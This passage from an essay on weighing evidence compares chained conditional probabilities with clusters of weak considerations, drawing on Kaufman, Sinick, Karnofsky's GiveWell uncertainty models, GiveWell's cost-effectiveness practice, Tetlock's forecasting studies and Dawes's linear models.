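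Yudkowsky's worst example was a cryonics estimate by Kaufman, who defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman's probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes, but the most likely one, reviving the frozen body itself, seemed to have less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. Adding a route like that would barely change Hanson's 6%. Kaufman conceded part of the point about moderate probabilities. An early version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

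A reader of Yudkowsky's post found a harder problem. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a patient would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If this happened, one plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival technology more likely. Kaufman would have had to revise the probabilities of most later steps to account for this, in a chain of around thirty steps.

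Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes are all in the choice of steps and numbers, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never estimating probabilities this way. Kaufman notes that people routinely use this method to predict what fraction of potential customers will get through every stage of a sale, and that it works fairly well. A business can measure how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, so nobody has to imagine the earlier successes, as they must when estimating whether cryonics will work.

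### What eight weak considerations can do

A consideration with a likelihood ratio of 2 is weak. It doubles the odds, so by itself it moves even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Eight independent considerations of this strength double the odds eight times, to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

This total stays high after mistakes that would ruin a chain. If one of the eight considerations turns out to be worthless, the odds are still 128 to 1. If one points the other way, with a ratio of 1/2, they are 64 to 1. A small mistake repeated in every consideration does more damage. If all eight ratios should have been 1.5, the odds are only about 26 to 1. One strong piece of contrary evidence can also reverse the conclusion. A ninth consideration with a ratio of 1/1,000 would leave odds of about 1 to 4, so someone who has collected many weak considerations still needs to look for a decisive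 one on the other side.

Sinick's case about degrees and earnings shows how this might work when nobody can measure the ratios. Sinick offers six weak arguments that, on average, majoring in a quantitative subject raises a person's expected earnings, and finds a flaw in each.

Graduates in engineering, computer science and finance earn more than most, but they may have been more able or better connected to begin with. Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known highly paid jobs are in finance and software, which require quantitative skills, though school mathematics might be enough. Many quantitative subjects attract intelligent students, so a degree in one may impress employers, but there are other ways to impress them, and these subjects can lower a student's grades. Quantitative subjects test beliefs more objectively, which might make students better thinkers, but pay may depend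 more on social connections. It is conventional wisdom that quantitative degrees pay well, but conventional wisdom is often wrong. Sinick knows many clever people who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom and has never heard them attack this part of it, though they can't have examined all of it.

If each objection has a 50% chance of defeating its argument, and the six outcomes are independent, the chance that all six arguments fail is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Sinick admits that the objections overlap, since the problem of lower grades comes up twice, and ends up about 90% confident in the claim.

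The overlap may be larger than that. As Sinick notes, conventional wisdom about degrees probably comes from seeing that these graduates earn more. If ability explains the difference in earnings, the first argument and the conventional wisdom both fail, and the silence of Sinick's friends is much weaker evidence because the same pattern may have misled them. If we count those three arguments as one, four independent arguments remain, and the chance that all of them fail is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

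Neither 1.6% nor 6% is the probability that the claim is false, because an argument can survive its objection and still be weak, and a claim can be true even if every argument for it is bad. To get a probability for the claim, Sinick would have to estimate how much more likely these arguments would be to turn up if it were true than if it were false. That is difficult, especially since people can usually find six weak arguments for anything they want to believe. Sinick's answer is to compare the weak arguments on both sides. Sinick invited readers to add arguments against the claim about degrees, and reported that none had offered any beyond the objections already listed.

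### When the considerations share a cause

Sinick also describes a case in which this kind of reasoning fails badly. An investor is considering a start-up. Its sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like the sector, the plan looks good, and impressive people are joining. If the sector is in a bubble, these four reasons to invest are not independent. The bubble is making the sector grow and drawing impressive people into it. Like the investor, the colleagues haven't noticed the bubble, and the ideas that feed it have shaped the investor's opinion of the plan.

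Suppose, for illustration, that a good start-up has a 90% chance of showing each of four signs and a bad one has a 30% chance. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and if the signs are independent, their combined ratio is 81. Now suppose the investor sees a 10% chance of a bubble in which every start-up, good or bad, shows all four signs. A bad start-up's chance of showing all four rises from less than 1% to about 11%, and the combined ratio falls from 81 to about 6.4.

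More signs of the same kind don't help. If the investor checks ten signs and all are favourable, the ratio drops to about 4, and with twenty it drops to about 2. Even good start-ups usually have a flaw or two, so the more signs the investor checks, the more a perfect record suggests a bubble. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. In the cryptographic case, they calculate that some analyses understate the rate of false negatives by as much as a factor of 2⁸⁰.

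Dependence can also be a matter of degree, with errors that tend to go together but don't all come from one dramatic event. Suppose n people estimate the bakery's profits, all equally accurate, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the errors are identical. If each error has variance s², the variance of their average is

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

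With m independent estimates, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight estimates with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. However many people the owner asks, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

The formula also applies to the eight considerations with a likelihood ratio of 2, if they behave like measurements with normally distributed errors and all give the same reading. With r = 0.5, their combined ratio is about 2^1.8, or 3.4, so even odds become 3.4 to 1 instead of 256 to 1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds for cases like this and called the upper ones "remarkably low". Real considerations are rarely equally good or equally correlated, so the result is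 only a rough guide, but it does show that asking more people helps little if they all tend to make the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected of independent judges.

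The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models' mistakes may be less alike. But choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in this panel. The three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different developers, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026) had more encouraging results in labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. Judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

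### When varied evidence helps

Whewell thought a theory gained special support from explaining different kinds of facts. Bayesians usually explain this by saying that different kinds of evidence are less likely to be misleading at the same time. Preferring varied evidence is a good rule, but it has exceptions, because repeating a test can also show whether the test works.

Suppose a cheap kit tests water for a contaminant. It has a 20% chance of working perfectly; otherwise it is broken, and its light comes on at random in one test out of five. Someone can test the water twice with this kit, or once with it and once with an equally unreliable kit from an unrelated maker. Two positive results from the same kit have a combined likelihood ratio of 7.25, while two from different kits have a ratio of about 5.1. A broken kit rarely lights up twice in a row, so the second positive is good evidence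 that the kit works, which makes the first one more believable. With two kits, the second result does less to show that the first kit works.

The advantage of using the same kit twice disappears if a broken kit lights up half the time. Two positives then have a ratio of 2 if they come from the same kit and 2.25 if they come from different kits. The advantage also disappears if a broken kit gets stuck on one answer, because a second test with it adds nothing. So variety helps most when a faulty source would keep repeating its mistake. The investor's four signs were less varied than they looked because they all depended on the bubble, which was like a stuck kit.

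### Which mistakes ruin which style

Probability theory favours neither style. A chain gives the right answer if its conditional probabilities are right, and a cluster does if its likelihood ratios take account of dependence. But people who ignore dependence often underestimate the strength of a chain and overestimate that of a cluster. In the example of the strong or weak candidate, the hidden factor made success in all six stages far more likely than the separate probabilities suggested. In the investor's case, a hidden factor made four signs much less convincing.

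A false link does the most damage to a chain of reasoning, while a cluster suffers most when its considerations share a cause. Checking each point separately can expose a false link, but it would not have helped the investor, because the sector was in fact growing and impressive people were joining.

Finding a shared cause requires comparing the considerations with each other. Sinick suggests asking how each argument would fail. Arguments that would all fail for the same reason should count as roughly one argument, while those that would fail for different reasons are probably close to independent. This takes the close scrutiny usually associated with sequence thinking, and Sinick recommends using cluster and sequence thinking together.

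## Whether an uncertain argument should have limited weight

Even someone who carefully tracks shared causes has to decide how much weight to give an argument that is very shaky but would be enormously important if right. Sequence and cluster thinkers disagree about this more than about anything else. Sequence thinkers follow the argument if the stakes are large enough, while cluster thinkers limit its weight.

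*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), a technical supplement to the GiveWell post, describes a mistake that such a limit would prevent. Someone hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. They have no idea how likely this is, but any probability below one in a million seems overconfident, so they settle on one in a million. The expected value is then 10⁴⁴ lives, and the donation beats every alternative. The donor's confusion has led them to be sure of a very surprising conclusion. One in a million also can't be the right probability for every claim this uncertain. If ten million such claims contradict each other, at most one is true, so their probabilities can total at most 1, but they would add up to 10.

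In the extreme version, known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a dollar and promises to save an astronomical number of lives with it. Karnofsky would refuse, but he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is. So he objects to basing a decision on a bad estimate of tiny probabilities or huge numbers, not to the probabilities or numbers themselves.

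### Arguments for a limit

Karnofsky supports such a limit partly with the example of a drunk person who has found an excellent reason to jump from a height. A drunk person may find the argument for jumping excellent whether or not it is, so its seeming excellent is little evidence that it is (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A sequence thinker could therefore ignore the argument without setting a limit on its weight, although a fixed rule is easier to follow when drunk.

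Most donors, unlike the person in the comparison, are sober, and Karnofsky concedes in the GiveWell post that the comparison fits less well the more rational a person is relative to others. He adds that people easily overrate themselves on this, especially if they judge others by what they say and not by whether they achieve their goals. Doing nothing also isn't always as safe as it is on a ledge. For example, a drunk person who smells smoke should leave the building, even if the evidence of a fire is very uncertain.

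Karnofsky also expects most of a donation's good to come from effects nobody foresaw. By itself, this doesn't justify limiting the weight of an uncertain argument. Suppose a calculation puts a strange plan 10 points ahead of an ordinary one, and unforeseen effects could move the result by 1,000 points in either direction with equal probability. The strange plan is still 10 points ahead on average, so it is still the better choice.

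The answer changes if something predicts which way the surprises will go. Karnofsky thinks expert opinion often does, and that common-sense morality does too, because plans that violate it tend to have bad consequences that nobody listed. If those consequences cost the strange plan 50 points on average, the ordinary plan wins. This is a good reason to give expert opinion and common-sense morality a lot of weight, but it depends on an empirical claim that Karnofsky supports only with his impressions in the post.

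The third argument is that people should ignore their own judgment on any subject they know little about, just as amateur investors are advised to ignore their own stock picks. But share prices are hard to beat because many skilled people look for mistakes in them, and an amateur may know little about a subject that few skilled people have examined. If few people have looked for ways to reduce some risk, a lack of funding for a promising idea is weak evidence against it. The amateur may well be wrong about the idea, but has no equivalent of a well-informed market price to defer to.

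Karnofsky has also been too cautious at times. He reports that he initially resisted the arguments for giving to poor countries instead of rich ones, for letting more workers move between countries, and for worrying about certain global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later learned that people had researched these arguments much more thoroughly than he had thought. He had mistaken his own unfamiliarity with the research for uncertainty in the arguments, and anyone who limits the weight of uncertain arguments can easily do the same.

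His partial remedy is to act on some ideas that are probably flawed, if doing so helps people test and improve them. Founding GiveWell was an example. He and his colleagues believed they had found an underappreciated truth but did not yet know exactly what it was.

### Weighting estimates by their uncertainty

Karnofsky's formal model combines several estimates of how much good an action would do. Perspective i gives the estimate e_i. If someone corrected its mistakes and added whatever it left out, the estimate would probably change, and u_i is the standard deviation of the possible corrected values, roughly the typical size of the change. In the simplest version, with normally distributed and uncorrelated errors, the combined estimate is

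(sum of e_i/u_i²) / (sum of 1/u_i²)

This is an average that weights each estimate by 1/u_i², so doubling an estimate's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. Colin Rust pointed out in the comments on the GiveWell post that no other weighted average of uncorrelated estimates has a smaller variance, even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Rust also gave a version for correlated estimates.

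Karnofsky motivates the model with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses has a 50% chance. Both have expected winnings of $50, but the investor's poor record counts as a second perspective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this record implies an average loss of $20, with an uncertainty of $20, and that the uncertainty is $1 for the coin estimate and $100 for the business estimate. Combining each estimate with the record then gives expected winnings of $49.83 for the coin bet and an expected loss of about $17 for the business bet, so the investor should take the first and refuse the second.

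However, the formula does not always limit an uncertain argument's influence. Suppose the conventional estimate of a charity's value is 1, with an uncertainty of 1, and a speculative argument gives an estimate of a million. If the speculative estimate's uncertainty is also a million, the combined estimate stays almost exactly 1. With an uncertainty of 1,000 it is about 2, and with an uncertainty of 100 it is about 101. An argument's influence stays limited only if the square of its uncertainty grows at least as fast as the estimate. The limit therefore comes from an assumption about how wrong large estimates can be.

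An earlier post by Karnofsky, which GiveWell published, makes a strong assumption of this kind. It measures charities on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A donor makes a rough estimate, X, whose error has a standard deviation of X as well. Combining this with what the donor believed beforehand gives

X / (X² + 1)

The result is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Once X exceeds 1, a higher estimate should therefore impress the donor less. If K independent estimates all give X, the result is KX / (X² + K), which has a maximum of √K/2. That maximum is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four, and 1.5 for nine. Karnofsky concluded that once a charity's estimated value is reasonably high, checking it from new angles strengthens the case more than raising the estimate does.

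Commenters questioned the assumption that errors grow in proportion to estimates. One argued that the donor's prior belief already makes very high values unlikely, so enlarging the error as well counts the same doubt twice. Karnofsky made the assumption because he thought any very rough estimate has about the same chance, here 16%, of being for a charity that is really no better than average. That seems reasonable for back-of-the-envelope figures, but it would poorly describe a large estimate based on careful trials.

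Another commenter objected to the bell-shaped prior because it gives successes like the eradication of smallpox a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Karnofsky replied that the general conclusion would also hold with a distribution that makes extreme values more likely.

### Rival models or overlapping views

Beckstead found a case in which the inverse-variance formula seems to give the wrong answer. One model estimates an action's value at 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and another estimates it at 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives

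(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11/0.0101 ≈ 1,089

According to the higher estimate, the value is almost certainly far above 1,000, so Beckstead thought the combined estimate should be much closer to 10,000. Swapping the two uncertainties would raise the combined estimate from 1,089 to about 9,911, and he saw no justification for such a large difference. Karnofsky defended 1,089 because the lower estimate is so much more precise. He thought 1,089 seemed wrong only because the case is strange, with very little overlap between the two distributions.

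The lack of overlap is a bigger problem than this reply suggests. The answer of 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from the lower estimate and 89 from the higher one, so it has no realistic chance of being right under either model. Yet the formula assigns it an uncertainty of slightly less than 10, which is smaller than either model's. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in the GiveWell comments that if two models are similarly confident and disagree radically, one of them is probably badly wrong, the truth need not lie between them, and people should recheck their assumptions. A commenter on that post recalled that Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Karnofsky's earlier model. He had argued that when the prior and the evidence can't both be correct, the right response is to notice the confusion before multiplying anything.

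Beckstead suggested treating the models as alternatives, giving each a probability of being right, and averaging their estimates, weighted by those probabilities. With equal probabilities, the answer here is 5,500. The method suits some questions very well, such as one raised by a commenter on the earlier GiveWell post, who imagined a charity that claims to have a safe and effective HIV vaccine for $20 a dose. The charity is worth little if the claim is false and is extremely good if it is true, so a single bell curve centred on "fairly good" would describe its value badly.

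But treating the models as mutually exclusive removes the limit. If a model that puts an action's value at a billion has a 1% chance of being right, it adds 10 million to the average, whatever the other models imply. So asking whether perspectives are mutually exclusive comes close to restating the original disagreement. Karnofsky accepted that Beckstead's method would be correct for mutually exclusive models, but thought that people usually have several overlapping ways of looking at one question. Expert opinion and a cost estimate, for example, can both be informative about the same charity. Cotton-Barratt thought neither description could be strictly right, since no model is entirely accurate and different models rarely give independent information.

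The choice makes an enormous difference in Karnofsky's worked example, which combined three models with fat-tailed distributions, where extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. Karnofsky reported each distribution's median, or middle value, but called it an expectation, which normally means the average. Cotton-Barratt objected that this misled readers. One model had a median of 22,545 and an average of about 156 billion. If the three models were equally likely rivals, the overall average would be around 52 billion. Karnofsky's method gave a combined distribution with an average of 5,289 and a median of 961.

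Karnofsky added a disclaimer and argued that his conclusion also holds for averages. His reason was that making one model wildly more optimistic and uncertain has little effect on the combination, while making a model more robust has a large effect. The published figures seem to support this. In one variant, the median fell to 896 and the average barely changed, at 5,310. In the other, the median rose to 6,569 and the average to 11,674.

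His method takes the geometric mean of the three distributions. For each possible value, it multiplies the models' probabilities, takes the cube root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. One advantage is that updating on new evidence before combining the models gives the same answer as updating afterward.

Cotton-Barratt found a flaw in taking the square root of the product of two models' distributions. If one model is so vague that its distribution is practically flat, it contains no information and should not change the other model's distribution. But taking the square root spreads that distribution out. A bell curve's variance doubles, and the average of a fat-tailed distribution can rise without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped Karnofsky with the framework, acknowledged the mistake. They had first planned to multiply the distributions without taking a root and had forgotten to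 revise the text.

Near-duplicate models also distort the result, as happened when Cotton-Barratt added a slight variation on one method to an average of two methods. In Beckstead's example, treating a hundred slight variations on the estimate of 10,000 as separate models would raise the answer from 1,089 to 5,500, so limiting the weight of each argument doesn't help much if people can repeat the argument.

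### When the stakes really are enormous

In the GiveWell comments, Robert Wiblin gave a counterexample to limiting an argument's weight. In his example, people who believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system are comparing a charity that promotes space colonization with one that doesn't. The space charity gets 5 out of 5 for potential impact, because the solar system is so large, but it scores lower on everything else and loses overall. Then scientists discover 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, which makes the universe 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already had the highest possible mark for impact, so it still loses by the same margin as before.

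Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner could easily react in the same way. This is plausible if the donors have no idea whether the charity affects colonization at all. Their estimates of its value already ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude, which was too wide to be useful, and a larger universe just shifts that range. But the donors are certain of the discovery itself. However much good the charity would have done before, its success would now open up far more space, and a limit on the whole estimate discards this fact along with the guesswork. At the least, the donors should put more effort into finding out whether the charity's research works. Karnofsky had made a similar point in the earlier post, that a very high initial estimate can make further investigation more valuable.

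Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the highest-stakes decisions. Suppose a donor faces 99 decisions worth 1 point each and one worth 1,000. A cautious donor who gets every small decision right but misses the large one scores 99 points, while a donor who gets the large one and only half of the small ones right scores about 1,050.

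Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking sacrifices the average outcome in this way. He meant the case of the drunk person to show that sequence thinking can lead to plainly irrational choices, which is worse than being wrong most of the time. The disagreement depends on how often huge, uncertain claims turn out to be true, and neither had figures for that. Wiblin is right if it happens once in a hundred decisions, as in the example, but if it happens once in a billion, a donor who acts on such claims will waste almost everything.

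Beckstead also worried that several trivial reasons could outvote a serious one. For example, one choice might be weird, rude and against company policy, while someone can imagine a way for the alternative to cause a nuclear meltdown. The trivial reasons are certain and the meltdown is speculative, but Beckstead wanted a method in which the risk of a meltdown could still outweigh them.

Karnofsky's answer about the opera charity applies here too. He limits the weight of only extremely uncertain arguments, and being sure that something is rude doesn't make it important. A cluster thinker can also count general rules as perspectives, and the technical supplement endorses a relevant one, which is to take precautions against the most threatening risks a person can think of. But people can imagine a disaster following from almost any choice, including the opposite one. The risk of a meltdown should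 decide the matter if an engineer can explain how it would happen. It is much less clear that it should if people can only say that a meltdown might happen.

### GiveWell's own estimates

Karnofsky never meant the formula for practical use. GiveWell compares charities with ordinary spreadsheets. In 2022 it held a contest for criticism of its work, and several entrants argued that it was vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. An organisation that funds whatever has the highest estimates will tend to pick programmes whose estimates happen to be too high, and the noisier an estimate is, the larger that error can be. Noah Haber, one of the winners, recommended specifying a range for every input, running many simulations, and judging each programme by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th.

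GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, rejects that last step. GiveWell argued that it already reduces the inputs it distrusts, so judging programmes by a low percentile would penalise uncertainty twice. For example, one long-running study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. Nobody had replicated the result, and the treatment had much smaller effects on outcomes such as years of schooling, so GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect, which is a 1.3% rise in income.

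GiveWell agreed to publish more ranges. For example, its best guess was that a programme distributing mosquito nets in Uganda had 18 times the value of giving the money away as cash, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27 times. It also found inputs that it had not treated sceptically enough. To account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, its model reduced the benefits of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell thought most of this difference was probably noise.

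Cutting an effect to 13% is like the discount the sequence thinker applied to the space charity, and it would not be enough to correct a claim that was a million times too large. But GiveWell has sometimes gone further. In *How we work 3*, Arjmand explains how GiveWell estimated the number of young children's lives saved by chlorinating water. An analysis that pooled several kinds of water treatment had found a 30% fall in deaths. GiveWell arrived at 12%, partly by leaving out a trial that found a 63% fall. It considered that result too high to be believable, given how few extra households in the trial had chlorinated their water. GiveWell gave this very large effect no weight because it was so large, which is even stricter than Karnofsky's earlier model. Arjmand acknowledges that the choice was unorthodox. The trial was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 105%,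 so weighting by uncertainty would have reduced its influence anyway.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed averaging different models of the water evidence instead of excluding the trial. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) reports that their estimate for one programme was about 20% below GiveWell's, because three quarters of the weight went to indirect evidence, which had the lower variance. Other weightings of the two kinds of evidence could have cut GiveWell's estimate of the benefits by about half or raised it by about 40%. Averaging avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the choice of weights can affect the estimate just as much.

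GiveWell still relies on something close to cluster thinking for factors its models leave out. It asks whether experts are enthusiastic about a programme and whether the charity has a good record, and it doesn't always convert the answers into the units of the calculation. Everyone it consulted in finance and philanthropy said they would never base a decision entirely on a quantitative model.

In September 2026 GiveWell still called its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warned readers not to take them literally, though they remain the most important input into its grant decisions. It uses them mainly to find large differences and to check whether a programme clears a minimum, which in May 2026 was six times its benchmark for giving cash to poor people. When two estimates are close, it relies heavily on other factors. GiveWell can let large differences count because it mostly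 compares programmes with evidence from trials, and none of the comparisons involves stakes as large as the value of a galaxy.

### Knowing how uncertain to be

A former GiveWell analyst, who was the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness models for most of two and a half years, thinks that such adjustments often assume knowledge people lack. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* borrows David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that would work if people had something they usually don't have. The standard cure for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what one should have expected beforehand. That works for an organisation that has made many estimates and then measured the results, but nobody has done this for most charitable programmes, so the prior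 is another guess.

Karnofsky had defended using an intuitive prior without a formal calculation. The analyst found this odd, because anyone who can draw their prior can do the calculation, and suspected that Karnofsky's intuitions were not really probability distributions. To show how vague such judgments are, the analyst tried to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole brain on a computer within the analyst's lifetime, and moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

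The objection also applies to the inverse-variance formula, since someone has to supply u_i, and in Beckstead's example swapping two of its values moved the answer from 1,089 to 9,911. A donor who can't say within a factor of 100 how likely something is will hardly know how far their estimate is from a better-informed one. But the formula doesn't need an exact figure when the uncertainty is overwhelming. Whether the uncertainty of the million-point argument was one million or ten million, the combined estimate would stay almost exactly 1, so the objection does little to support the mugger's argument. It matters far more in cases like the deworming study, where the evidence deserves some weight but isn't strong enough to accept, and the size of the discount can decide whether a programme gets funded. The analyst advises using several models, testing them where results come in quickly, and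 learning more about the subject, which is close to what Karnofsky recommends without the formula.

GiveWell concedes that it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. Since 2025 it has tried to learn more through lookbacks, in which it returns to a grant after two or three years and compares its original expectations with what it now thinks happened. These reviews can also be wrong. Less than two weeks after publishing *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, GiveWell found an error in one of its impact estimates and had to correct it.

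Estimates can also turn out to be too low. After new research, GiveWell now thinks GiveDirectly's main cash-transfer programme does three to four times as much good as it had believed. GiveWell had been using that programme as the benchmark for all the others.

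## Evidence on which style judges better

Charities' results arrive slowly and are hard to measure, so they provide little evidence about which style of reasoning is more accurate. Political forecasts are easier to score because an election has a winner. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky argues that successful forecasting systems resemble cluster thinking, since they combine several models and give little weight to any model that contradicts the rest. He cites Nate Silver's account of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

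### Foxes, hedgehogs and formulas

Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among them. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, yet they barely outperformed a rule that gave every outcome the same chance. A group of undergraduates did far worse.

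Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy, but the experts' style of reasoning did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to distinguish hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists their scores on a scale where the average expert gets 0 and higher is better.

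| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's recent past | 0.035 |
| Statistical models using past values of several variables | 0.070 |

The foxes' lead over the hedgehogs supports Karnofsky, but the foxes trailed the statistical models by more than they led the hedgehogs. The best foxes could predict about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, and the models 47% on average. Each model is a single explicit formula, like the bakery owner's calculation with likelihood ratios. It adds up many inputs that each move the forecast a little, rather than relying on a chain of steps that must all hold.

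Foxes were also more willing than hedgehogs to change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes revised their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Tetlock couldn't assign people to be foxes, so their advantage may have come from this willingness rather than from using several perspectives.

A later forecasting tournament did include random assignment. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team both improved accuracy. But the training taught people to average several estimates, look at comparable past cases and use proven statistical models where these existed, so its success doesn't show which habits helped.

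According to a Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, hedgehogs occasionally got the most far-fetched predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also made many wrong ones, such as a global depression. This strength matters for Wiblin's worry about rare, high-stakes decisions. Some hedgehogs argued that their errors were the right ones to make, because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, and the foxes still scored better. That is some evidence against Wiblin, although no such adjustment could settle what to do about stakes as large as a galaxy.

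### Why averages do well

The average of the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The average forecast of people who each rely on one idea can therefore be about as accurate as that of people who each use many.

The reason is easiest to see with squared errors. For any group of forecasts,

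squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one hedgehog gives an event a 95% chance, another gives it 5%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.9025, which average about 0.45. Their average forecast, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. Two foxes who say 60% and 40% have an average squared error of 0.26, and their average forecast is also 50%, with an error of 0.25. Averaging barely improves the foxes' accuracy because they had already moderated their own views. Tetlock told Silver that foxes often do in their heads what someone else would do with a group of hedgehogs.

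By this measure, an average can't be worse than its typical member, but it can be worse than its best one, and it can't remove an error that every member shares. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the crowds were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

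### Fixed rules and overall impressions

When people combine considerations about one case into a judgment, instead of averaging many people's forecasts, the method of combining them makes a large difference. Mellers and colleagues note that simple statistical models often outperform intuition in areas ranging from graduate admissions to parole.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed how simple these models can be in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes put all the facts on a common scale and gave them equal weights, so the only decisions left were which facts to include and whether each counted for or against.

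In one of Dawes's examples, human judges predicted the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting the ten facts equally gave a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 from weights fitted to data from other students. Even random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

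Equal weights can beat fitted ones because weights fitted to a small set of past cases partly reflect chance patterns in those cases. The exact weights also matter less when the facts being weighed are correlated. An applicant with high test scores usually has good college grades too, so moving some weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking.

The judges had difficulty partly because they were inconsistent. A linear model fitted to their predictions applied the weights they seemed to use in the same way every time. This consistency made it more accurate than the judges, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the students' grades.

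Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) combined the results of many such comparisons between formulas and experts who used their overall impression of an applicant, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, and the experts' had a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation predicted, about 19% and 8%. The experts were less accurate than the formulas even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

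Both the experts and the formulas considered many facts, and neither used a chain of reasoning. These results support weighing considerations by a fixed rule and count against weighing them by feel, which is how most people would do cluster thinking. Newman's "unwritten summing-up" seems to be unreliable. There is so much evidence that Great Britain is an island, Newman's own example, that even careless weighing gives the right answer, but errors matter a great deal when the considerations are closely balanced, as they are for the bakery's owner.

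Equal weights also resemble Karnofsky's limit on uncertain arguments, since they keep a person from deciding halfway through a case that one exciting fact should count for more than all the others. GiveWell's practice in 2014 was somewhat similar. It rated charities on several criteria, roughly on a scale from poor to excellent, and favoured those that did well on many of them.

A fixed rule can fail when something unusual happens. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A collapsed bridge on the bakery's delivery route would likewise justify ignoring the other signs. But the experts in Kuncel's comparison were free to make as many exceptions as they liked and still didn't beat the formulas, which suggests that people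 can't reliably tell which facts justify an exception.

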